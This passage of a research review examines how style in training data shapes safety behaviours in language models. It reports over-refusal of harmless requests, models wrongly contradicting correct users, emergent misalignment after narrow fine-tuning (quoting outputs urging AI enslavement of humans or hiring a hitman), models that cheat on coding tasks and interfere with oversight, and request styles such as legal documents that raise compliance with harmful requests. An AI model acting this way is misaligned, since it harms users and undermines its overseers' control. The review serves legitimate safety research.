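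The author is around 80% confident that the overall story is correct, but thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. An automated research system carried out many of the experiments, and nobody reviewed its code in detail. Spot checks confirmed that the released code reproduces the main figures. This makes a reporting error less likely, but it would not reveal a flaw in the passages themselves.

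Such a flaw could make lying look either weaker or stronger than it is. A model trained to be honest and harmless might write mild lies and mildly bad advice, which would make both features look weak. The experiment with passages full of absurd falsehoods is evidence against this for lying, since exaggerating the falsehoods did not help lying win clear contests. But Haiku's lies might all share some turn of phrase, which would give a classifier an extra clue and make lying look stronger.

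Models pick up the habits of whichever model wrote their training data. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared DPO on replies from a single pair of models with DPO on replies from a more varied pool, keeping the prompts and the difference in quality the same. Reward accuracy, which is how often the model being trained scores the better reply above the worse one, differed by about 27% between the two. The paper concluded that replies from a single pair of models contain systematic signals besides quality, and that the model being trained exploits these signals without getting better at the task.

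Sycophantic replies can also be recognisable from their vocabulary. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), researchers trained a classifier that saw only which words a reply used, with more weight on words that were rare across the collection. Its score is the probability that it rates a random sycophantic reply above a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifier scored 0.88 on factual questions and 0.84 on matters of opinion for replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 0.97 and 0.91 for those from Gemma-3-12B-IT. Probes on the models' activations scored only 0.03 to 0.08 higher for Llama and 0.01 to 0.03 higher for Gemma.

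If Haiku's sycophantic passages contain similar giveaway words, sycophancy ranked low despite them, and agreement with a false claim must be a very weak cue alone. If the passages lack such words, a classifier trained on real conversations might separate sycophantic from honest replies more easily than the ranking suggests, though partly by learning the giveaway words. Running the same contests on passages written by several models, or by people, would show how much the ranking depends on the writer.

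### Spurious patterns under three training methods

An earlier, independent study allows a partial comparison of training methods. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from replies marked individually as good or bad. They used Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and built nine training sets, each with a different spurious pattern. Each set had two versions, one with the pattern in 10% of the examples and one with it in 90%. They tested the resulting 162 models on a wider range of problems.

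The table gives average accuracy across the three model sizes, in per cent, first with 10% and then with 90% of the examples affected.

| Pattern in the training data | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct solutions contain a certain common word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: all correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
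| Documents: correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents: correct answers come only from the last 70% of the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Documents: the preferred reply is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: replies may use only three words | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

Making superficial marks, such as the spurious word or date, far more common never changed average accuracy by more than 2.4 percentage points. The large losses came from training sets that were too narrow, especially the one that taught models to reply "no answer". Supervised fine-tuning had the largest losses. On two further instruction tasks, most models scored close to zero regardless of the training data. Shuieh and colleagues concluded that no method is the most robust in every case.

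This does not necessarily contradict the August 2026 finding that DPO and supervised fine-tuning follow the same features. Shuieh and colleagues measured whether a model could still do the task, so a model that added a needless date to a correct answer lost no marks. Also, one example in ten lacked the pattern even in their 90% version, while the 2026 contests allowed no exceptions.

The training settings also differed. The supervised runs went through the data three times with a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.00002, while the DPO runs went through it once with a rate of 0.000003. DPO's accuracy on document questions stayed between 28% and 31% for every pattern, as one would expect if training had barely changed the models. Its apparent robustness may therefore be partly due to fewer passes through the data and a lower learning rate. None of the nine patterns involved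 lying, sycophancy or harmful advice, so the study can't confirm or refute the low rank of the safety features.

As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the ranking. In the closest later experiment, which concerns behaviours that a model adopts, a research group fine-tuned models to show more or less of each of 24 propensities, or behavioural tendencies, and measured how the others changed. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, by group member megasilverfist (2026), reports on a competition to predict these side effects. The predictions of the best outside entry, Quine, had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the results, or 0.28 if its blanks count as predictions of no change. The highest attainable score was 0.85. These side effects are evidently much harder to predict than the winner of a contest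 between two cues, and it is unclear whether feature strengths would help.

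## When style decides whether a safety behaviour appears

A chat model has to refuse some requests, correct some users and help with the rest. Each training example of these behaviours has a phrasing and layout as well as content. If the model learns to respond to the phrasing instead of the content, it may refuse harmless requests, comply with harmful ones or contradict users who are right. The ranking is only indirect evidence about this, because the study behind it, *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, concentrated on classifiers and mostly left to future work the spurious correlations in models that act. Faults in widely used models and a few controlled experiments provide better evidence.

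### Searching for misplaced behaviours

Murray and colleagues built one tool to find such faults and another to trace them to the training data. They call the cause "chunky" post-training because developers assemble the data from separate collections, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour.

The search tool, SURF, only needs to send prompts to a model and read the replies. A researcher describes a fault, such as contradicting a user who is right. SURF starts with a long list of prompt attributes, such as being in Russian or asking for a one-word answer. In each round, it draws up to five attributes at a time and has a language model write about 360 prompts that fit them. The target model replies, and a judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100, where anything above 70 is a clear fault. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each attribute a the weight

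w(a) = Σ s_j, summed over the kept prompts j that have attribute a,

where s_j is the prompt's score. It draws attributes for the next round in proportion to these weights, so after 5 to 15 rounds the search has settled on combinations that reliably produce the fault.

The table shows what percentage of 75 prompts from the end of each search produced a clear fault. The commercial models date from autumn 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Tülu 3 is an open model from 2024.

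| Model | Contradicts a user who is right | Refuses a harmless request | Ignores distress or other needs | Adds needless code | Adds needless maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52 | 100 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 100 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 1 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 100 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 13 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 13 | 100 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
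| Tülu 3 | 85 | 97 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

SURF looks for prompts that cause trouble, so these are not the rates that ordinary users would see. A figure of 100% means that the search easily filled its list. Still, when Murray and colleagues reworded the 45 worst prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 replies to each version, the faults mostly recurred in tens of per cent of replies. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, made the faults much rarer in Claude models.

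It is often hard to tell from a model's answers which property of a prompt triggers a behaviour. Haiku 4.5, the model that rejects correct sums, answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts. It did the same with "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never with "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Only the wording differed, but Murray and colleagues found no clear rule for which wordings produce a "no".

### Tracing faults to the training data

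All of Tülu 3's training data is public, so the model's faults are easier to explain. The tracing tool, TURF, first has a language model list ten attributes of the prompt and ten of the reply for every supervised fine-tuning example. Given a faulty reply, it picks out the attribute that makes the reply wrong and finds the 1,000 most similar reply attributes in the training data. It then counts which kinds of prompt go with them, and the attribute of the faulty prompt with the highest count is the suspected condition.

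Tülu 3 sometimes writes code that nobody asked for when a prompt uses elaborate vocabulary. TURF attributed 831 of the 1,000 closest matches to such vocabulary. "Elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single collection of coding problems.

The topic of a question can also determine whether a model refuses. Several of Tülu 3's training examples contain refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and the trained model refused all sorts of harmless questions about that phone.

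Layout can even determine whether the model reasons before it answers. Murray and colleagues took 1,500 logic questions from BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests, and laid them out like the data-extraction exercises in Tülu's training data, which call for very short answers. Although the new prompts didn't ask for short answers, Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens on average, often replying with a single word, and its accuracy was 14% lower. The answers from Qwen2-7B, which was trained differently, changed little in length or accuracy, so the new layout had not simply made the questions harder.

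Later training with DPO and reinforcement learning did not reliably remove these habits. It strengthened some and weakened others, in ways Murray and colleagues could not predict. The 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3 share the same supervised data, and all three learned the habits the researchers measured.

### Correcting users who are right

The closest of these cases to sycophancy involves coconot, a set of about 11,000 prompts in Tülu's training data meant to teach the model to push back, reject false premises and be less sycophantic. In about 250 of them, the user asks when someone invented something that the person did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the training reply says that he didn't.

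The model learned to reject true claims with the same phrasing. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it denied that he had. The training data cover three of the four combinations of phrasing and truth:

| | "When did X invent Y?" | Other phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | about 250 examples, model corrects the user | other coconot examples, model pushes back |
| True premise | few or no examples | ordinary questions, model answers |

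All the filled cells fit the rule "correct the user if the premise is false", but they also fit "correct the user if the premise is false, and also whenever the question has this form". The two rules differ only in the empty cell, where the question has this form but its premise is true, and there the model corrected the user anyway. The ambiguity is milder than in the contests behind the ranking, where the two features always occur together, because the other coconot examples reject false premises in questions of many other forms. The model still learned the unwanted clause.

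Murray and colleagues then retrained models with different amounts of each kind of example. Removing the false invention questions or adding true ones with proper answers reduced the wrongful corrections. Removing the rest of coconot also reduced them, so the general training in pushing back had made the problem worse. All these models still rejected false claims more than 90% of the time.

That last figure suggests the models could tell true inventions from false ones. A model that accepts most true claims and rejects over 90% of false ones, all in the same form, must be using something other than the form. The original data didn't make the model use its knowledge of which inventions were true.

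Putting earlier exchanges before the question lowered the rate of wrongful corrections, even when those exchanges contained the same kind of rebuttal. Murray and colleagues think the model had learned the format as a short question with nothing before it, so any context made the prompt less like its training data.

### Refusals that depend on the requested format

Style can suppress refusal as well as trigger correction. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) collected 2,134 harmful requests from seven standard tests. They separated each request's harmful aim from the wording that sets the form of the answer, such as asking for a list or an article. Of 36 models, 32 complied more often with the full request than with the aim alone. The effect did not correlate significantly with a model's size or release date.

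One weakness of this comparison is that removing the style wording may reduce a request to a bare phrase, and a model may fail to comply only because the request is unclear. In a further test, the researchers added six styles to 50 harmful aims. Asking for a list raised compliance by an average of 1.5 percentage points, while asking for Shakespearean English raised it by 28.7 points. An unclear baseline can't explain the difference between these styles. However, asking for a legal document raised compliance in only 16 of the 36 models.

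Xiao and colleagues avoid the problem in their fine-tuning experiments by comparing responses to the same styled requests before and after training. They fine-tuned models on 10,000 harmless instructions, all in one style, and then tested them on harmful requests in that style. The table gives the change in compliance in percentage points.

| Style of training and test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
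|---|---|---|---|
| List | +26.9 | +28.0 | +7.5 |
| Poem | +29.1 | +39.4 | +28.2 |
| News story | +39.7 | +34.2 | +1.6 |
| Legal document | +70.5 | +56.7 | +43.7 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 | +13.2 | +16.0 |
| Code | +11.4 | +36.0 | +2.9 |

In a smaller experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless instructions and tested every combination of training and test style. Refusal weakened in every combination, but most when the two styles matched. Training on instructions in varied styles weakened it least. Mixing in instructions with no particular style also reduced the effect, as did adding a few refusals in the matching style.

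After training on requests for lists, the model also became more likely to comply with harmful requests that asked for a list in different words. Compliance rose much less for harmful requests that shared only the word "create" with the training prompts. The model had apparently learned to respond to being asked for a list, a fairly abstract property of a prompt, and not just to particular words.

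Some of the weakening of refusal after fine-tuning is unrelated to style. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned seven chat models on harmless data with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Training on Alpaca, a popular collection of general instructions, lowered refusal rates in all 21 runs, by a median of 22 percentage points. Data for specific tasks mostly changed them by only a few points. A linear probe could still identify harmful requests after the models had become less likely to refuse them, so the models still had the information about harm, but it influenced their behaviour less.

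### Preference data with the wrong labels

Unlike in these fine-tuning experiments, some of OLMo 2's training data rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, compared the 7-billion-parameter model before and after DPO. It used 120 prompts from a collection of real conversations, each combining a harmful request with a formatting constraint such as a word limit. After DPO, the model complied with many prompts that it had previously refused. When the researchers removed the constraint, both versions refused. For one request, the later model complied in 95% of attempts with a word limit and in none without it. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

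To find the cause, the researchers took 150 prompts on which the two versions behaved differently. For each prompt, they subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the compliant reply, then averaged the results into one vector. They computed a similar difference for each of the 378,000 preference pairs in the training data, subtracting the rejected reply's activations from the preferred reply's. Pairs whose difference pointed in the same direction as the vector were the most likely causes.

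In the top pairs, the prompt was a harmful or explicit request, often with detailed instructions about tone and format, and the preferred reply complied while the rejected one refused. Removing the 30,000 most suspicious pairs before retraining cut harmful compliance by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected replies in those pairs instead cut it by 78%. The replies had been written by 20 models, and removing every pair with a reply from the four worst cut harmful compliance by 84%.

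The model learned substance as well as style, including the harmful compliance that the training data rewarded. But other pairs in the same data rewarded refusing similar requests, and the formatting constraint partly determined whether the model complied or refused. This may be because GPT-4o chose the preferred replies by grading them against a set of criteria. If the criteria included following instructions, a refusal would lose more marks on a request with many instructions than on a plain one.

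Sycophancy can also depend on a narrow condition. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) trained models with DPO on the preference data behind the OLMo models and found almost no change in sycophancy averaged over many topics. But when users asked nonsensical or pseudo-profound questions about physics, the trained model responded with praise, while the original had replied neutrally. Blank and colleagues found a large increase in sycophancy after training on what appears to be the same data, but they measured whether a model gives in when a user says it is wrong.

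### An annotation that marks the right answer

In most real cases, it is unclear how well a model could have done by following the substance. Jia and Wu (2026) removed this uncertainty in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* by using questions that the models could answer. They fine-tuned three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice common-sense questions. Every training answer was correct, but each correct option carried the note "(Reward: 5)" and each wrong one "(Reward: 0)", so a model could learn either to answer the question or to pick the option marked 5.

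When Jia and Wu moved the 5 to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 16% for models trained without notes. "Florp" worked as well as "Reward" in training, so the word's meaning hardly mattered. Telling two of the models to ignore the note had almost no effect.

With the notes removed, the same models still got 72% to 78% of the questions right, so an ordinary test would miss the problem. The models hadn't lost the ability to answer, but when a note was present, it determined their response.

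Qwen3-8B followed misplaced notes far less often when the notes in its training data were less reliable. On a set of science questions, it followed a misplaced note on 94.6% of items if the training notes had always been right, and on 5.3% if they had been right half the time. Its accuracy without notes was 86% in the first case and 91% in the second.

Models do not always keep the ability to answer without notes. On maths word problems, models trained with half-reliable notes scored between 81% and 87% without them, while models trained with perfectly reliable notes scored between 32% and 41%. Jia and Wu could not say why maths was different, because the training setup also differed.

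They also tried DPO on Qwen3-8B, using the correct letter as the preferred reply and a wrong letter as the rejected one. The option with the misplaced note scored highest on 81% of questions at one DPO setting and 62% at another, compared with 99% after supervised fine-tuning. These percentages are based on the model's scores for the next letter rather than its finished answers, so they are weaker evidence about behaviour.

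The experiment is relevant because developers put quality labels and scores into training prompts, and because it shows that a model can fail to use knowledge it has even when every label is right. However, an annotation is an unusual kind of style, and choosing an option is not a safety behaviour. A check for broader misbehaviour found none in the models that had learned to follow the annotations.

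### How reinforcement learning selects a condition

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both use fixed examples. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own replies, so the result depends on what the model already tends to do. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, describe a model as a mixture of policies, or ways of behaving:

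π(y|x) = w₁π₁(y|x) + w₂π₂(y|x) + …

Here π(y|x) is the probability of reply y to prompt x, and each weight w is how often the model follows the corresponding policy. Training may change the weights without changing the policies.

Researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train a small Gemma model to reply as two characters, Alice and Bob. Every question began with the label A or B. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. At first, the model replied as each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers to A questions only. After that, it replied as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model had not forgotten the answers.

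Barzdukas and colleagues also proved a result about policies that earn the same reward. In their simplified version, each weight depends on a score η, with w proportional to exp(η), and training raises expected reward by adjusting the scores. The score of policy i then changes at the rate

dη_i/dt = w_i(r_i − r̄),

where r_i is the policy's average reward and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture. Policies with above-average rewards grow. If i and j both earn the highest possible reward r*, subtracting one rate from the other gives

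d/dt ln(w_i/w_j) = (w_i − w_j)(r* − r̄).

As long as worse policies remain in the mixture, r* is greater than r̄, so whichever of the two policies started with the larger weight stays ahead and the gap between their weights grows.

Suppose one policy refuses harmful requests and another refuses any request written in a style that only harmful requests have in training. Both earn full reward, but if the model starts out slightly more likely to follow the style, training will widen the gap. For the same reason, a model that starts out attending to harm would become more consistent about it.

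Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that the setup is artificial, and the outputs of real models do not explicitly identify which policy is being followed. The researchers varied one element at a time, for example by having one policy reason in English and the other in Chinese, and found broadly the same pattern. But they had to build the policies in beforehand, so the experiments show what happens when a model already has such conditional habits, not how often ordinary training creates them.

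### Strong style or missing examples?

Murray and colleagues blame the training data more than any general preference for style. The training examples show that a behaviour should occur but rarely show where it should stop. If that is the whole explanation, a few well-chosen examples near the boundary should help more than thousands far from it.

Harmful requests usually contain harmless parts, such as "Can you help me" or a mention of making a video. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained to refuse such requests also starts refusing the harmless parts. They removed the harm from each training request and kept the rest. A version of Llama 3 whose refusal behaviour had been removed refused 4% of these harmless remainders. After training on harmful requests paired with refusals, it refused all of them. Rewording the remainders to be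 less like the originals lowered the refusal rate, most clearly when the training also included general harmless examples.

They then compared two sets of harmless examples to include in the training, one with about 22,000 general instructions and the other with 248 examples based on the harmless remainders. The Llama model refused 96% of school maths problems with the large set and 1% with the small set. Switching to the small set also cut refusals of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones from 96% to 56%, but compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 8% on one test.

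This is good evidence that missing examples cause much of the problem, as are the retrained Tülu models and Jia and Wu's unreliable notes. But it doesn't explain why the model so often learns a rule based on form when the incomplete data fit several rules, including the right one. Jia and Wu's models came to rely on a nonsense word and a number even though they could already answer the questions. And even after training on the 248 matched examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless questions that looked harmful.

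In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts from several subject areas, deliberately giving each area its own sentence pattern (a fixed sequence of parts of speech). The 7-billion-parameter model completed 92% of the facts correctly in the usual pattern and 51% in a pattern from another area. When the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, which should have changed the answer, the model still gave the original answer 90% of the time. With random words in the same pattern, it gave that answer only 22% of the time, so sentence structure was not enough by itself. The researchers also found that such links between structure and subject could weaken refusals in OLMo 2 and GPT-4o.

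The form of the training reply may also influence the choice. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training replies that include a stock refusal sentence with replies that only explain what is wrong with the request, and examines which words in a prompt affect the model most. With explanations alone, the most influential words were meaningful in over 97% of cases. With stock refusals, the model relied on words less related to the content in about 90% of cases. A stock sentence is the same whatever the harm, so a model can learn when to produce it without learning anything about the harm. An explanation has to fit the particular request, which encourages the model to use the request's content.

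The two explanations are compatible, because a gap in the data makes the wrong rule possible, and the features that a model finds easiest to use influence which rule it learns. It is unclear how often models follow style in practice, because researchers mostly publish cases in which a gap led to bad behaviour. SURF is designed to find faults, and nobody has counted the cases in which a model met an unfamiliar combination of style and substance and behaved correctly. A fairer test would take many pairs of style and safety features, leave one combination from each pair out of the training data, and use the remaining combinations to train a model to refuse or correct. Researchers could then count how often the model follows each feature when it meets the missing combination. Adding counterexamples a few at a time would show how many a model needs before it responds to harm or falsehood rather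 than style.

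## Whether harmful, sycophantic or dishonest behaviour is itself hard to instil

Most of the evidence suggests that models pick up lying, sycophancy and harmfulness as habits quite readily, even though a classifier that can rely on either lying or a style feature usually relies on the style. A few thousand examples of faulty code or bad advice can make a model malicious on subjects that never came up in training. Ordinary preference data has also unintentionally made models more willing to help with harmful requests.

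### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no comment pointing it out. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. Its answers included a claim that AIs should enslave humans and advice to a user who had had enough of their husband to consider hiring a hitman. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

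The flawed code alone does not explain the broad misalignment. When Betley and colleagues kept the code but had the user ask for security flaws, for example for educational purposes, the model did not become broadly misaligned. They suspect that the apparent intent behind the replies matters more than their content. Supplying a flaw for a lesson lacks the malice of slipping the same flaw into someone's program.

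Fine-tuning can also instil one kind of harmful behaviour without another. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests complied with them but did not become malicious in other contexts. The models fine-tuned on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, but they gave harmful answers to innocent questions and were more likely to deceive than the control models.

Even fine-tuning on lists of numbers can make a model misaligned. Betley and colleagues told a language model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences, which often included numbers such as 666 and 911. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on these sequences with the instruction removed. The resulting model gave misaligned answers, most often when a question had the same format as the training prompts. Fine-tuning on sequences generated without the instruction had almost no effect.

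The insecure-code models behaved similarly, giving more misaligned answers when they had to reply in a Python template. So they learned a broad disposition to give such answers, and the format of the prompt partly determined how often they did.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the experiment to advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers from any one field made it misaligned on 44 test prompts, while fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. For example, after training on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

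Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The comparison is not quite even, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the researchers counted as incoherent instead of misaligned. Still, an error does not have to be obvious to influence a model's behaviour, and subtle errors would presumably be harder for a wrong-advice classifier to detect.

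Reinforcement learning had the same effect. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, with a grader that rewarded incorrect replies. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer. In its reasoning, it sometimes adopted another character, such as a "bad boy persona". They concluded that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has an internal representation of it.

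### Personas inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for such a representation with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set (2.1 million for GPT-4o). Many of these directions, or internal features, correspond to a recognisable idea.

The researchers measured how active each internal feature was on the test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 whose activity increased most. They added each one to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted it from the fine-tuned models' activations to see whether misalignment went away. Ten features did well on both tests. One of them, called the "toxic persona", had the strongest effect on misalignment and was active in every misaligned model they examined.

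OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that, in GPT-4o's pretraining text, this internal feature responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal and a villain in a story. Subtracting the feature almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but it worked less well in the model trained on bad legal information.

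Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some of a model's helpful internal features. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activity had fallen most, many of which related to explaining, answering questions and giving advice. The one that had fallen furthest is most active at the marker that opens each assistant reply, and restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. Several of these features had only a limited ability to make the original model misaligned when suppressed, so they seem to protect against misalignment more than their absence causes it.

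These results help to explain how a feature such as lying can rank low and still be easy for a model to learn. The ranking measures how much the lies in a passage change a model's activations as it reads. A model can adopt a harmful persona just by making more use of a way of writing that it learned in pre-training, and this then affects its replies on every subject.

Fine-tuning can also remove misalignment as easily as it instils it. OpenAI reports that when it continued training the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on secure code, 120 examples brought the model's misalignment down to zero.

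Safety training does not cause the effect. Wang and colleagues found as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests as in the safety-trained version. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model that had only been pre-trained. It answered every question with code, so they placed the test questions inside the code of a web application. In this setting, it gave misaligned answers more often than the chat version did.

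The original model also influences the result of fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recorded the original models' activations on each test prompt and used them to predict how harmless the fine-tuned models' answers would be. The predictions accounted for between 22% and 52% of the variation in harmlessness scores.

### Why the broad habit can fit better than the narrow one

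In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Giving bad advice only about medicine would have fit the training data as well as general malice does, and to a human reader it seems the more natural lesson. When the researchers added good advice on other subjects, the model still became broadly misaligned if the bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data. With less than that, it didn't learn either the bad medical advice or the broader misalignment well.

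To train a narrow model, one that gave bad advice only about medicine, the researchers had to penalise any change in its answers outside medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. But a broadly misaligned model fitted the medical training data better with a smaller change to its weights, and was damaged less by random changes to them. When the researchers removed the penalty and kept training the narrow model, it became broadly misaligned.

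One possible reason is that the narrow rule requires the model to decide whether each question is medical. Suppose it is confident to degree c that the rule applies, and otherwise answers normally, which gives the bad reply almost no chance. Let p be the probability of the training reply for a model that always gives bad advice. The narrow model then gives the reply a probability of about cp. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, called the loss:

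−ln(cp) = −ln p − ln c.

A model that gives bad advice on everything has a loss of −ln p. Giving bad advice only on medical questions adds −ln c, where c is the model's confidence that the question is medical. This extra loss is 0.05 nats at 95% confidence but 2.3 nats at 10%. A few borderline questions, such as whether to see a doctor or a dentist about jaw pain, could therefore favour the broad rule even if all the training questions are medical.

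This is still a hypothesis. Models are good at recognising medical questions, so the added difficulty may usually be small. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why a single change to the model produces both bad medical advice and praise for dictators. The most likely reason is that the two occur together in the text models learn from, where a character who does one kind of harm is often willing to do others.

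The bad advice came from a language model given a short instruction to be subtly harmful, and the supervised fine-tuning results may be partly explained by the fine-tuned model learning that instruction from the advice. This cannot explain the reinforcement learning results, because there the model wrote its own answers and received only a score.

Zhang and colleagues varied how the learning rate changed during training, looking for a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed harmless elsewhere. They found no large improvement, though they may not have reached a truly different solution.

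The data in these experiments contain only bad replies from one field, with no examples of where the behaviour should stop. The tests of trained behaviour described earlier paired one class of prompts with truthful replies and another with dishonest ones, so a model could fit the data only by learning when to be dishonest. A developer who trains a model without such a contrast should expect the behaviour to spread to other kinds of prompts.

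### How much this resembles ordinary training

Models fine-tuned on a single theme are also unusual in how they process unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 such models, six of them emergently misaligned, with their originals and finds that the difference in activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web text reveals the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers amplified this difference in a model trained on risky financial advice, the model answered a request for a joke by recommending high-growth stocks.

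The researchers suspect that the models overfitted to data in which every example shares one idea. Mixing in ordinary pre-training text mostly removed the traces, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. They warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may not be realistic stand-ins for models given ordinary chat training.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on wrong answers written by people caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, although they deceived more and interfered more with oversight.

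However, a model can learn a behaviour from a small part of a large and varied dataset. Tülu 3's supervised training data reportedly contain about 220 prompts on the model's identity among some 940,000 examples. These teach the model who made it, but the trained model also credited its maker with other companies' models. So few examples were enough to change what the model said about AI systems and their makers, even though AI self-reference is one of the weakest cues in the ranking.

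Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They planted five traits in the data used to train Llama-3.1-8B: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict and a habit of mentioning goblins. They rewrote the replies to 5% of the supervised fine-tuning prompts. Then, for 5% of the DPO prompts, they added preference pairs in which the preferred reply showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. The model acquired all five traits, and it mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to standard test questions.

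Overconfidence and avoidance of conflict are close to the safety features, since an overconfident model states doubtful claims as fact and one that avoids conflict may not correct its user. The model learned them from the same small proportion of examples as it did formality and cheerfulness. This does not show that the two kinds of trait are equally easy to instil, because the researchers did not look for the smallest number of examples each one needs. But a small share of a dataset's examples can change how a model behaves towards its users, even when the dataset is not narrow.

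### When a style brings opinions with it

Training on a style can also change what a model says. In one experiment, a researcher took 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-4o-mini also rated almost all of the rewritten excerpts as politically neutral, and rated more of the rest as left-leaning than right-leaning.

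The researcher fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these texts, then gave it the Political Compass test ten times. The test scores economic views from left to right and social views from libertarian to authoritarian. The fine-tuned model's answers were significantly more authoritarian than the original model's. Mixing the rewritten excerpts in equal parts with Wallace's own wording made the change smaller but did not remove it.

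Trump's style is unusual because it belongs to a famous person with well-known opinions. The model may have linked the style to Trump and then adopted his opinions, much as models trained on bad advice seem to adopt a villain's persona. A style that isn't associated with a particular person might have less effect on the model's opinions.

Another possible explanation is that the rewriter passed on its own traits. Language models can pass traits to one another through apparently unrelated text, such as lists of numbers, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 come from the same company. Repeating the experiment with a rewriter from another developer would test this. Questionnaire answers are also weak evidence of how a model would act.

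Even so, a developer who finds that a model has learned the tone of its training data cannot assume that it has learned only the tone. The models trained to sound warm also agreed with more false beliefs, which is directly relevant to sycophancy.

### What people's preferences reward

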